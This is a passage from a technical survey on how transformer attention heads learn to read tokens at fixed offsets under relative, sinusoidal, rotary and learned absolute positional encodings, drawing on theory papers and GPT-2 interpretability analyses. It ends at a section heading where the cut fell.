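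The gradient on $w_1$ grows only logarithmically with the number of positions, because later rows have more candidates and contribute less. With 256 positions, the first 16 rows supply 40% of it. Late rows gain most from sharing because they use a weight that the early rows have helped train. Sharing helps less at long distances, where fewer rows train each weight. Of the 256 rows, 56 train the weight for distance 200, and only one trains the weight for distance 255.

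A model with a relative bias should therefore learn a previous-token head in fewer steps and equally well at every position, but the count doesn't prove this. A higher learning rate could make up for small gradients, and Adam, a common optimizer for language models, already adjusts each parameter's steps for the size of its recent gradients. The rows of a sequence also share tokens, so 255 rows provide less evidence than 255 independent examples. Real learned absolute encodings, unlike the table, share some parameters across rows too.

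Sharing can also hurt when different positions have to read different distances back, as in the irregular diagrams that the table can learn, because a relative bias uses the same weights at every position and can only be a compromise between those distances.

### Several parents and several heads

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof of Nichani and colleagues to tokens with several parents. Each token in the data depends on the tokens at a set of offsets, such as 1 and 2 positions back. These offsets are the same in all sequences, but the transition probabilities differ between sequences. The model sees $L$ tokens and predicts the next one.

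The first layer has at least $M$ heads, each with its own numbers for distances 1 to $M$, where $M$ is larger than the largest true offset. Distance 0 is not available, so a head cannot read its own token, a shortcut that Nichani and colleagues had to rule out with an assumption about the data. A feed-forward layer then combines the heads. It has one trainable coefficient $c_S$ for each set $S$ of up to $D$ heads, and the second attention layer uses the result to compare each position $l$ with the position to be predicted:

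$$s_l = \sum_{S} p_S \prod_{h \in S} \big\langle v_l^{(h)}, v_{L+1}^{(h)} \big\rangle, \qquad p_S = \frac{c_S^2}{\sum_{S'} c_{S'}^2},$$

where $v_l^{(h)}$ is what head $h$ copies to position $l$. If head $h$ copies exactly the token $h$ steps back, the product is 1 when the two positions have the same tokens at all the offsets in $S$, and 0 otherwise. The second layer multiplies $s_l$ by a trainable number $a$, applies a softmax and averages the tokens with these weights. An ordinary induction head is the case where $S$ contains only offset 1.

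Training favours the set with the highest value of a modified $\chi^2$ mutual information. When all histories of a given length are equally common, this is

$$\tilde I(S) = \frac{I(S)}{d^{|S|}},$$

where $I(S)$ is the ordinary $\chi^2$ mutual information between the next token and the tokens at the offsets in $S$, and $d$ is the number of possible tokens. The division penalizes large sets, whose exact matches are rarer. With one parent per token, the true parent always wins in this setting.

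When each token has two parents, training can select a wrong offset. Suppose the tokens are 0 and 1, and each token is the sum of the previous two modulo 2 with probability 0.9 and the opposite value otherwise. Offsets 1 and 2 together have $I = 0.64$, though neither is informative alone. Applying the rule twice shows that each token equals the one three steps back with probability 0.82, so offset 3 has $I = 0.41$. After the division, offset 3 has 0.205 and the true pair has 0.16. Training would therefore select offset 3, even though no token depends directly on the one three steps back.

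### Three stages, and a large head start

Chen and colleagues train the model by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exact average loss. They train one group of parameters at a time. In the first stage they train only the coefficients $c_S$, and the share $p_S$ of the best set approaches 1 exponentially fast.

In the second stage only the distance numbers change. For a head $h$ in the selected set, the lead of distance $h$ over any other distance $i$ satisfies

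$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(w_h^{(h)} - w_i^{(h)}\right) \ge a\,\alpha_i^{(h)}\,\Delta,$$

where $\alpha_i^{(h)}$ is the head's weight on distance $i$ and $\Delta$ is the gap in $\tilde I$ between the best set and the runner-up. The sequence length does not appear in this bound. In the proof for the table, each entry's gradient had a factor of $1/T$. Here too each row contributes about $1/L$, but there are about $L$ rows and their contributions add up. The stage still takes a time of order $L/(a\Delta)$, because the weight on wrong distances falls only in proportion to $1/t$ and the proof continues until it is of order $1/L$.

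In the third stage, $a$ grows quickly at first and then slowly, to about $\frac18 \log L$. The trained model differs from the exact matching rule by at most order $L^{-1/8}$, so halving this bound requires sequences 256 times longer.

The theorem requires $L$ to be large, every transition to have at least some fixed probability, and $a$ to start no larger than order $L^{-3/2}$. It also requires each head to start with a preference for a different distance, and this condition is much stronger than it looks. Rearranging it shows that head $h$ must begin with a weight on distance $h$ of at least

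$$\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{14\,\tilde I(S^*)}\right)^{-1/(2H)},$$

where $S^*$ is the best set and $H$ is the number of heads. Since $\Delta$ cannot exceed $\tilde I(S^*)$ and the setting needs at least two heads, this is always above 98%. The heads read different offsets because the starting values assign them different offsets. Gradient flow then selects the useful heads and sharpens them, whereas in the proof of Nichani and colleagues the attention starts out uniform.

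The experiments also started each head with a bias toward one distance, though a weaker one. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 chains of length 100, a tenth of them for validation, with three possible tokens and true offsets of 1 and 2. Each of the three heads began with a weight of 3 for its own distance and 0.01 for the others, which puts 91% of its attention on that distance. After training in stages, the first two heads read offsets 1 and 2 almost exclusively, and the third had barely changed.

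When everything was then trained together, including the query, key and value matrices in the first layer, the wrong set, offsets 2 and 3, dominated at first. The correct set later overtook it and the loss fell sharply, but the correct set's share settled at about 0.6. The query and key matrices ended close to zero, which supports leaving content out of the first-layer scores in this task.

The model trained in stages also worked on sequences of up to 1,000 tokens, ten times the training length. Its loss generally fell as the sequences grew, since a longer sequence contains more examples to match. The extra length made little difference to the first layer, because each head divides its attention among the same three distances at any length, so additional tokens don't reduce its weight on the right one.

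### Both encodings in the same model

A more direct comparison comes from Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*. They repeated the one-step calculation of Bietti and colleagues for a relative encoding that adds a fixed random vector $r_{-k}$ to the key of the token $k$ steps back. The first layer's attention matrix then learns to link $r_{-1}$ with the embedding of each possible current token. After one gradient step, the strength of each link is roughly proportional to

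$$\sum_{t} \frac{P(t_q = t-1)}{t},$$

where $t_q$ is again the position at which the trigger first occurs. Under absolute encoding, row $t$ receives only its own term of this sum. Under relative encoding the terms add up, and every position uses the total.

The links are shared across positions but not across tokens. Wang and Sato point out that a token missing from the training data has no link to $r_{-1}$, so the relative model fails on it, while the absolute model can still attend to the previous position. A single number per distance would avoid this problem because it does not depend on the current token.

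In their experiments with sequences of 256 tokens, the relative model stored over 90% of the desired links. The absolute model failed to store most of the links for positions after 128, even though its training sequences included those positions. They also trained both models on 128 tokens and tested them on 256:

| | Accuracy, up to 128 | Accuracy, up to 256 | Attention to previous token, up to 128 | Attention to previous token, up to 256 |
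|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Relative | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The gap in attention is much larger than the gap in accuracy. These results agree with the calculation, which is approximate and makes much the same simplifying assumptions as the one by Bietti and colleagues.

### Early training on ordinary text

Im and colleagues use ordinary text instead of artificial data and train all the weights together instead of in stages. They analyze attention-only transformers with several layers and T5-style distance numbers, trained to predict the next token. When the weights start at zero, the first gradient step changes only the output matrix. The value matrices start to change in the second step. The distance numbers and the query–key matrices start to change in the third, because attention again gets no gradient until the values affect the prediction.

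After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the leading term of the distance numbers is

$$\left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\,\delta_k ,$$

where $\delta_k$ measures how well tokens $k$ steps back predict the next token, compared with other tokens in the same row. It is a sum over all rows, computed from statistics about which words follow each other and which words appear in the same contexts. The early preference for a distance therefore depends on how useful its tokens are for prediction, and nothing in the formula singles out the previous token. The leading term is also the same in every layer, so it cannot explain why some layers later contain previous-token heads and others do not.

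To test the formulas, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with 200-token sequences and a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights (1 means the same direction) was above 0.998 at every check over the first 100 epochs. At ten times that learning rate, it was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and still above 0.7 after 100, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

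This is far better than the theorem guarantees. For this model and the lower learning rate, the theorem covers only five gradient steps, and its error bound for the distance numbers is larger than the predicted numbers. Support for the formulas therefore comes mainly from the experiment, whose reported similarities cover the query–key, value and output matrices but not the distance numbers. Attention mattered little at this stage. Removing the leading term from a layer's attention weights raised the loss from 5.349 to at most 5.361, whereas removing it from the output matrix raised it to 8.287.

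### Positions that training never reaches

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, prove that relative weights carry over to longer inputs in a case where absolute ones do not. The output at each position is a weighted sum of signals from that position and its two neighbours:

$$y_i = \alpha f_i + \beta\,(f_{i-1} + f_{i+1}), \qquad f_i = \theta^\top x_i ,$$

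where $x_i$ is the input at position $i$ and the vector $\theta$ is the same at every position.

In training, only the first $n_1$ positions contain random inputs and the rest contain zeros. At test time every position contains random inputs. The model is a one-layer linear transformer, without a softmax or a causal mask, that computes

$$\hat y_i = c^\top \sum_r b_{ir}\, x_r .$$

Under absolute encoding, $b_{ir}$ is a product of the trainable vectors for positions $i$ and $r$. Under relative encoding, it depends only on $i-r$.

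Sabbaghi and colleagues train the model by gradient descent on unlimited data, with a very small weight decay, which pulls unused parameters towards zero. Under absolute encoding, the vectors for all positions after $n_1$ end up near zero, so the model ignores those positions at test time. Under relative encoding, the first $n_1$ positions provide examples of distances −1, 0 and 1, and the learned weights apply at every position. Weight decay also sends the weights of unseen distances to zero, which is the correct value for them.

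A softmax head would not get this last benefit, because a bias of zero still gives a distance some attention, and hundreds of unseen distances together could outweigh the correct one. The theorem explains why a relative rule transfers to new positions, but it does not show whether a softmax head keeps its attention concentrated on the target in longer text.

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a BERT-style model with softmax attention to add numbers of up to five digits. The version with absolute encoding failed sharply at six digits. With a trainable vector for each distance, the model generalized to much longer sums, although its accuracy fluctuated between checkpoints, declined gradually as the sums got longer, and dropped abruptly at 50 digits. They attribute that drop to the input format, because at 50 digits the padding that had always separated the two numbers disappeared. They also chose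 the best checkpoint using a small set of longer sums, so the result shows that training can reach this level of generalization, but not that it does so reliably.

To try to teach the absolute model the same regularity, training examples shifted to the left with zeros were added. The model got more than 99.9% of new shifted examples right but still failed on longer numbers with nonzero digits where the zeros had been. The relative model failed to generalize when multiplying by three-digit numbers. In multiplication, each digit of the multiplier is multiplied by every digit of the other number, so the relevant digits are not at a fixed distance.

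## Sinusoidal positions: a solution that exists but is not always learned

Learned position vectors start out unrelated to one another, whereas a single rotation carries every sinusoidal position vector to the one $K$ places earlier. One weight matrix can therefore implement a fixed-offset rule for all positions, including those far beyond the training length. But training only constrains the matrix at positions in the training sequences, and many matrices that work there fail at later positions, as did the sinusoidal head that Han and colleagues fitted at length 20.

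### One rotation for every position

Write each pair of components with the cosine first, as $(\cos i\theta, \sin i\theta)$. This is a point on a circle at angle $i\theta$. Moving from position $i$ to position $i-K$ turns the point back by $K\theta$, whatever $i$ is. Each pair has its own speed $\theta_m$ and so its own angle, but none of the angles depends on $i$. Let $S_K$ be the matrix that turns all the pairs back together, so that $S_K\, p_i = p_{i-K}$. With $W = S_K^\top$, the position–position part of the attention score becomes

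$$p_i^\top W p_j = (S_K\, p_i)^\top p_j = p_{i-K}^\top p_j = \sum_m \cos\big(\theta_m (i-j-K)\big).$$

No cosine exceeds 1, and all of them equal 1 when $i-j=K$. The score therefore peaks on the position $K$ back in every row.

Take two pairs, one turning by 90° per position and the other by 10°, and let $K=1$. Position 8 has the angles 720° (the same as 0°) and 80°. Turning these back by 90° and 10° gives 270° and 70°, which are the angles of position 7. The same two turns take position 9 to position 8. The scores in row 8 are:

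| Position read | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pair | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Slow pair | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Score | 0.98 | 2 | 0.98 | −0.06 | 0.87 | 1.77 | 0.64 | −0.50 |

The fast pair separates position 7 from its neighbours but gives position 3 the same value. The slow pair separates positions 3 and 7. A softmax over these scores puts only 30% of the weight on position 7, and multiplying $W$ by 10 raises this to 91%.

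With these two speeds the pattern repeats every 36 positions, so positions 7 and 43 would tie in row 44. Han and colleagues prove that exact ties never occur if the speeds have no common period. They also checked offsets up to about 50,000, beyond the sinusoidal encoding's longest wavelength, and the peak was still in the right place.

But the peak is not very sharp. Han and colleagues use 16 pairs by default, with speeds falling from 1 radian per position to about 0.00018. The construction gives the target a score of 16 and each of its neighbours 15.31. The fastest pair accounts for two-thirds of that difference, and the ten slowest together account for about 0.1%.

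### Fitting at length 20 and reusing the weights

To find out which matrix training would produce, Han and colleagues first fit $W$ using only the position vectors of a 20-position sequence, without a transformer or tokens. They train $W$ so that a softmax over the positional scores puts its weight on the target in each row, using 400 steps of the Adam optimizer with a small weight decay. They then compute the scores on a longer sequence with the same $W$.

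The causal mask keeps the added positions out of the first 20 rows, so those rows cannot change and only the new ones need checking. The transfer share is the fraction of new rows in which the target has the strictly highest score.

Separately, they trained small transformers on the same tasks, with a vocabulary of 12 tokens and 64-dimensional vectors. Each model trained for 2,000 steps on sequences of 10 to 20 tokens. The experiment covered every combination of:

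- five encodings: learned absolute, sinusoidal, rotary, ALiBi and none
- seven tasks: reading 1, 2, 3 or 5 positions back, reading the first position, copying, and reversing
- three model sizes: one layer with one head, two layers with four heads each, and four layers with four heads each
- five random starts
- five test lengths: 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80

That makes 525 trained models and 2,625 measurements. In the copying task, the distance to the target grows with the sequence length, and in the reversing task it also changes from row to row, so neither task is an example of fixed-offset attention.

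For the previous token, the sinusoidal fit has a transfer share of 0.50 at length 40 (10 of 20 new rows), 0.45 at length 60 (18 of 40) and 0.34 at length 128 (about 37 of 108). The fitted matrix gets worse gradually, and between positions 61 and 128 its peak lands on the previous token in only about 28% of rows. The rotary fit is correct in every new row.

The trained models differ in the same direction. At length 60, their accuracy on the new rows was:

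| Encoding | Position to read | Transfer share of the fit | Accuracy, one layer and one head | Accuracy, two layers and four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 1 back | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Rotary | 5 back | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Sinusoidal | 3 back | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Sinusoidal | the first | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Random guessing among 12 tokens would give an accuracy of 0.08. The larger model was no better at reading the token three positions back with sinusoids. With more layers, some models with ALiBi or no positional encoding began to read fixed offsets on longer sequences, even though their transfer shares were zero. No sinusoidal model did so.

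In the smallest model, Han and colleagues counted a combination of encoding and task as generalizing if its accuracy on new rows was at least one half. Six of the 35 combinations generalized, all with a transfer share of 1.00. No other combination had a share above 0.36. The result also held in larger models with 64 tokens and 128 dimensions.

### Many matrices fit the training positions

Sinusoidal encoding does have a solution, despite these results. The rotation matrix is correct at length 20 and at every other length. Han and colleagues also used linear programming, a method for satisfying many inequalities at once, to find a matrix that reads the previous token at both the training length and a longer one. But the fit at length 20 produces a different matrix. They describe this as the gap between existence and selection.

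Sixteen sine-cosine pairs make a vector of 32 components, so $W$ has 1,024 entries. A sequence of 20 positions has only 210 allowed pairs of positions, and so only 210 scores. At least 814 independent changes to $W$ therefore leave every training score unchanged. Many of these changes alter the scores at position 21 and beyond, which the training loss does not include.

Many further changes to the matrix have almost no effect on the training scores. The slowest pair turns by only 0.2° over 20 positions, so its cosine stays almost exactly at 1, and the cosines of several other slow pairs are nearly the same. The difference between the cosines with speeds 0.01 and 0.0056 is 0.014 at position 20, 0.12 at position 60 and 0.47 at position 128. During training, a matrix that gives this difference a large weight therefore produces about the same scores as one that gives it no weight, but their scores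 are very different at later positions.

Features like these are ill-conditioned, meaning that some combinations of them vary far less over the data than others. The condition number is the ratio of the largest variation to the smallest. At realistic numbers of frequencies, Han and colleagues found condition numbers from about $10^4$ to $10^{11}$ wherever the features were not fully redundant. A tiny change in the training scores can then correspond to an enormous change in $W$, so correct scores at length 20 are little evidence that $W$ will give correct scores at length 60.

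The form of the gradient helps explain why training does not lead to the rotation on its own. In the associative-memory account of Bietti and colleagues, learning a previous-token head amounts to adding up outer products $p_i\, p_{i-1}^\top$ over the training positions. For a sinusoidal encoding, a typical entry of such a product, for any offset $K$, is

$$\cos(i\theta)\cos\big((i-K)\theta\big) = \tfrac12\cos(K\theta) + \tfrac12\cos\big((2i-K)\theta\big).$$

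The first term depends only on the offset and is part of the rotation matrix. The second depends on the position and averages out only if the pair turns far enough during the sequence. Products of components from different pairs also have to average out. Over a long sequence the sum approaches a mixture of the right rotations, but in 20 positions only the three fastest of the 16 pairs complete a full turn. For the others, the sum still contains patterns specific to the first 20 positions.

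By this argument, longer training sequences should help, but doubling the length was not enough. In a smaller set of runs, Han and colleagues trained one-layer models at lengths 10, 20 and 40 and tested each at three times its training length. Rotary models could read one and three positions back at all three training lengths, but sinusoidal models could not do so at any of them. At length 40, only one more pair completes a full turn.

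Adding frequencies made the fit worse. These are the transfer shares from length 20 to length 60:

| Sinusoidal pairs | Entries in $W$ | 1 back | 3 back | First position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

More pairs give the head more ways to represent the correct rule, but also more ways to fit the first 20 positions without it. The spacing of the wavelengths matters too. Replacing the usual constant of 10,000 with 1,000 or 100,000 lowered the share for the previous token to 0.17 and 0.15, respectively.

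The rotary fit can fail in fewer ways because every row uses the same curve over distance, which has 32 coefficients when there are 16 pairs. If distance 1 scores higher than distances 0 and 2 in row 20, it also does in row 60. The only new distances that could outscore it are those that never occurred in training. A sinusoidal head doesn't guarantee this even for the nearest tokens, because a general $W$ can score the same distance differently in every row.

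Sinusoidal heads did well when the target was a fixed position in the sequence. They could read the first position on longer sequences, and in additional runs with two other positions near the start, they were at least 97% correct at length 80. The head does not need to track its own position for this task. The slow cosines stay close to 1 at all these lengths, so a query can use them as a constant signal to match the same key vector each time. To find the previous token, the query must match a different key vector in each row, and beyond position 20 both the query and key vectors are new.

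### Where the fit and the trained models disagree

The fit is only a stand-in for a trained transformer, and it is misleading in some cases, including the sinusoidal previous-token head. At length 40, the fit gets half the new rows right, while the trained one-layer models got 14% right on average, not far above guessing. The transfer shares of 0.45 and 0.34 at greater lengths are also results for the fitted matrix, not accuracies. Across the four sinusoidal fixed-offset tasks, a higher transfer share did not go with higher accuracy (rank correlation −0.20).

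In 12 of the 160 one-layer measurements with a transfer share of at least 0.5, the trained model was less than 70% accurate. Five of these were the sinusoidal previous-token runs at length 40. Another five were rotary models reading the first position at length 30, where the fit had a transfer share of 0.80 but the trained models were only 13% accurate. The other two were single runs of sinusoidal models reading the first position.

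Errors are also possible when the transfer share is high, because a target with the highest score can still get only a small part of the weight. This may contribute to the rotary model's accuracy of 0.87 for the previous token, but it does not explain why accuracy was perfect for the token five back.

The trained model sometimes did better than the fit. Han and colleagues slowed all the rotary frequencies by a common factor and trained one-layer models to read three positions back. The fit failed in every new row, but at 0.03 times the normal speeds, where the fastest pair turns by less than 2° per token, the trained model was 88% accurate at length 60, the same as at the training lengths. Matching tokens by content cannot explain this, because the current token contained no information about the answer, and Han and colleagues offer no explanation. At 0.01 times the normal speeds, the model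 did not learn the task even at the training length.

The result also depends on the fitting method. When Han and colleagues tried the smallest matrix that comes closest to the target pattern in the least-squares sense, the rank correlation between transfer share and trained accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.56. Matrices chosen in different ways at length 20 thus behave differently later, as one would expect if the training positions barely constrain the choice.

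### GPT-2 small arrives at a helix

Models with learned position vectors can learn something like sinusoids without having them built in. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, has a trainable 768-dimensional vector for each of its 1,024 positions. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions accounted for about 90% of the variation in these vectors, and that the positions lay along a helix in those dimensions. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia plotted had a clear helix, including five that a group at Stanford had trained separately, but the largest, GPT-2 XL, did not.

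Moving $K$ places along a regular helix takes the same rotation and the same shift along its axis at every position. A reader of the post suggested that this explains the shape, because it lets a head look back a fixed number of tokens with one operation. The shape may also follow from the statistics of text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that if the statistical relationship between items depends only on the distance between them, the main components of their learned vectors are sines and cosines. The theorem concerns word vectors, such as those for years, and its simplest version requires the items to form a closed loop. Positions in text have a similar symmetry, so the same mechanism could produce the helix, but this is only an analogy.

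Yedidia found that the first and last positions on the helix were outliers. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, suspect that the last vector received too little training, because training computed no loss for a 1,025th token. When they calculated positional scores for the last five query positions in one first-layer head, the curves for the first four nearly coincided, while the curve for the final position was flat around zero.

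Kamoda and colleagues also worked out how GPT-2's first layer uses the position vectors. The model adds a trainable constant to each query, and multiplying this constant by the position vectors produces a score that rises almost steadily along the sequence. Since the causal mask removes everything after the current token, the rising score favours recent tokens. The position–position term adds a wave that is also high near the current token. Together, the two terms predict that head 7 will attend mostly to the nearest tokens, and its average attention at position 500 in real text showed the same pattern. This pattern favours nearby tokens in general rather than a token at a fixed offset.

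### How GPT-2 small finds the previous token

The clearest previous-token heads in GPT-2 small are in later layers. A follow-up forum analysis from August 2023 examined three of them: L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11. L2H2 means head 2 of layer 2, with both numbered from zero. On average, L2H2 and L3H3 gave the previous token about twice as much weight as all other tokens combined, and L4H11 gave it about a hundred times as much.

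The analysis first replaced the position vectors in each group of ten neighbouring positions with their average. The heads' attention patterns and the model's output hardly changed, although heads that relied directly on these vectors to find the previous token should have failed. Performance began to drop only with groups of about 50 to 100 positions.

The model therefore had to be getting finer positional information from somewhere else. Feeding it a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average vector at a given layer isolated this information, since the identical tokens differed only in position. At layer 2, the resulting vectors formed another helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the original but with a different shape. Averaging these vectors in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damaged its attention pattern. The first two layers apparently rebuild the positional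 signal. The causal mask can help, because each position has a different set of earlier tokens to attend to.

Later work supports part of this account. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that a group of early heads in GPT-2 small writes information about absolute position into the vectors. A linear readout of their contribution accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in position. Three of these heads attend mostly to the first token, which always supplies the same value, but how much they attend to it can vary with the query's position, and so can their output.

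L2H2 does not use its helix as the rotation construction would. That construction would aim each query at the point one place back, where the score would have a smooth maximum. Neighbouring points on a helix are so close together that their scores would be almost equal. If one turn took 100 positions, for example, the positions on either side of the target would score only 0.2% less in the turning components. Any interference from the token vectors could then move the peak.

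The query instead points along the helix, towards later positions. Near the current position, the score changes in proportion to the sine of the angle rather than the cosine. With 100 positions per turn, one step changes the score by about 6% of its maximum, roughly 30 times as much as with the cosine. The score keeps rising towards later tokens, but the causal mask removes those after the current one.

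This alone would make L2H2 attend to the current token. But the head also gives a lower score to any token that matches the current one, which removes the current token from the competition and leaves the previous token with the highest score. A simple calculation indicates how steep the rise must be. If scores rise by $s$ per position and the current token gets almost no weight, the previous token's share is

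$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s} + e^{-2s} + \cdots} \approx 1 - e^{-s}.$$

A share of two-thirds, as in L2H2 and L3H3, requires $s$ to be about 1.1, which still leaves 22% of the weight on the token two back.

If the previous token is the same as the current one, the head lowers the previous token's score too. As expected, the forum analysis found that repeated tokens disrupted the pattern. These heads attend to a fixed offset only approximately, because where they attend depends partly on what the tokens are.

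L4H11 is much more precise because it builds on the earlier heads. Its scores have a real peak at the previous token. Averaging the positional vectors in groups of ten just before the head did little harm, but preventing every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupted the head's pattern. This suggests that earlier heads mark each position with information about the token before it, and that L4H11 attends to the position that matches this information.

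The analysis also tested whether L4H11 matters for copying. In a prompt where GPT-2 small gave "turtle" a 99% probability of being the next word, redirecting the head's attention and doubling its output made "pirate" the most likely, at 65%. Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changed, so other heads probably supply much the same information. Most of these tests used individual prompts, and they examined a trained model, so they don't show how gradient descent produced it.

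Suppressing the current token helps only with an offset of 1, because a head has no equally simple way to also exclude the previous token. Larger offsets need a peak in the positional score, which learned position vectors can provide. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines a small two-layer, attention-only model. Its author ran the model on the position vectors without the tokens. In one first-layer head, the score peaked one position back, with nearly equal scores on either side, as in the rotation construction. In another, it peaked two positions back, with 59% of the weight there, 28% one back and 10% three back. With random tokens added, the second head spread its attention over roughly the last five tokens.

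## Rotary and learned absolute positions compared in a single attention head

GPT-2 small needs several layers to produce a sharp previous-token head from its learned position vectors. Singh and colleagues studied a much simpler case, training a single attention head to copy the token $K$ positions back, once with rotary encoding and once with learned absolute encoding. Both versions learned the task perfectly at the training lengths. On longer sequences, the rotary head mostly kept working, while the absolute head did little better than chance.

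### The same task under two encodings

Each sequence consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 20, and the model must output the token $K$ positions before the last one. The other tokens give no information about the answer, so the model has to find it by position. The model has one head of width 64 and a linear output layer, with no MLP or layer normalization. Singh and colleagues trained it for 4,000 steps on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 48 tokens. They used eight random starts for the main comparison, with $K=1$.

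Both heads reached an accuracy of 1.00 at the training lengths. At length 48, the rotary head still had an accuracy of 0.83. On sequences longer than those in training, the absolute head's accuracy was about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for guessing. The same gap appeared for $K=2$ and $K=3$.

Accuracy at the training lengths cannot distinguish the two solutions. The model predicts only at the last position, which is always one of positions 8 to 16. For $K=1$, the absolute head therefore needs only nine separate links, such as the one from position 12 to position 11.

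### A shared direction, turned back by $K$ steps

A rotary head can ignore content only if its keys are nearly the same for every token and so are its queries. Training brings the head close to this. In the heads trained by Singh and colleagues, the average key accounts for 69% to 82% of the keys' mean squared length, depending on $K$. If the keys shared no direction, this fraction would be about 1.6%. It rose from 4% to 74% in the first 200 training steps and levelled off near 80%.

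Averaging over tokens leaves a score that depends only on the distance $k = i-j$. Up to the usual factor of $\sqrt d$, it is a sum of cosines:

$$\phi(k) = \sum_m r_m \cos(\theta_m k - \gamma_m).$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the speed of pair $m$, and $r_m$ is the product of the lengths of the average query and the average key in that pair. The angle $\gamma_m$ is how far the average key is ahead of the average query before the rotary encoding rotates either.

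No cosine exceeds 1, so the score cannot exceed the sum of the $r_m$. It reaches this ceiling at the target distance $K$ exactly when

$$\gamma_m = K\theta_m \quad \text{(up to full turns) for every pair with } r_m > 0 .$$

The average query must point in the direction of the average key turned back by $K$ steps. For $K=3$, the angle between them must be 3 radians (172°) in the fastest pair and 2.25 radians (129°) in the next. The rotary encoding turns the query $K$ steps further than the target's key, which cancels this difference and aligns the two. The score is then $\sum_m r_m \cos(\theta_m(k-K))$. The sinusoidal construction gives the same curve with all the weights $r_m$ equal.

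The table gives the cosine similarity between the average query and the average key, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The last column gives the unturned similarity that a perfectly aligned head would have if it weighted all 32 pairs equally.

| $K$ | Query and key turned back $K$ steps | Query and unturned key | Unturned, if perfectly aligned with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
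| 2 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.40 | 0.80 |

The turn clearly matters for $K=2$ and $K=3$. The unturned values also show that the shared direction lies mostly in the fast pairs. If all pairs had equal weight, the key would keep most of its direction over three steps, because the slow pairs barely move. The unturned similarity for $K=3$ would then be at least about 0.4, even allowing for the imperfect alignment, but the measured value is −0.40.

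The alignment that Singh and colleagues describe as necessary is needed only for the score to reach its maximum at the target. A head whose pairs are somewhat misaligned can still score the target highest at every length of interest. The trained heads are misaligned in this way, yet their highest average attention fell on the correct distance at all lengths up to 48 and for every random start. Singh and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent must arrive at this arrangement.

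A similar geometry appeared in a different task. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a 12-layer rotary model on sequences in which a number tells the model how many positions to look back. They constructed a head for this task by giving every key the same vector and rotating each number's query back by that many positions. They then plotted the keys and queries of one trained layer, in the rotary pair that contributed most to its attention, and saw a similar pattern, though they judged this by eye and did not measure the alignment. Singh and colleagues tried a smaller version, in which the last token determined whether the offset was 1 or 3, and a single head solved it at the training lengths. A rotary head can thus change its offset with the current token, provided its keys still share a direction.

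### Why one frequency is not enough

The construction by Urrutia and colleagues uses a single rotary pair and works only up to a maximum length fixed in advance. A bound from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, shows how quickly this becomes impractical. Their head uses only the fastest pair, which turns by one radian per token, and has the score $\beta\cos(i-j-K)$. The target scores $\beta$, and a position $u$ steps away from it scores lower by $\beta(1-\cos u)$. In a context of at most $N$ tokens, the weight on the target is at least

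$$1 - N e^{-\beta\Delta_N}, \qquad \Delta_N = \min_{1\le u\le N} (1-\cos u).$$

A whole number of radians never makes an exact number of full turns, so $\Delta_N$ is never zero, but it can be tiny. Nineteen radians is three turns plus 0.15 radians, which gives a gap of 0.011 for distances up to 20. Forty-four radians is seven turns plus 0.018 radians, and the gap drops to 0.00016. To limit the position 19 steps from the target to a tenth of the target's weight, $\beta$ must be about 200, and to do the same for the position 44 steps away, it must be nearly 15,000.

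A slower pair would avoid these near repeats but barely distinguish neighbouring positions. If a pair took 48 tokens to complete one turn, the positions next to the target would score only 0.009 below it. Combining several fast pairs solves both problems. The next table gives the gap $1-\cos(\theta_m u)$ for the three fastest pairs in a head of width 64.

| Steps from the target | Fastest pair | Second | Third | Total |
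|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 19 | 0.011 | 1.11 | 1.31 | 2.43 |
| 25 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 44 | 0.00016 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 1.08 |

The second pair separates the target from the positions 19 and 44 steps away from it. Like the first pair, though, it nearly repeats at 25 steps, so the third pair is needed to separate the target from that position.

As in the sinusoidal construction, slow pairs add little. Singh and colleagues varied the constant that sets the pairs' speeds, normally 10,000, in heads with $K=2$. Accuracy at length 48 was 1.00 with constants of 1,000 and 10,000. It was 0.97 with 100,000, which slows most of the pairs.

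### The previous token is an exception

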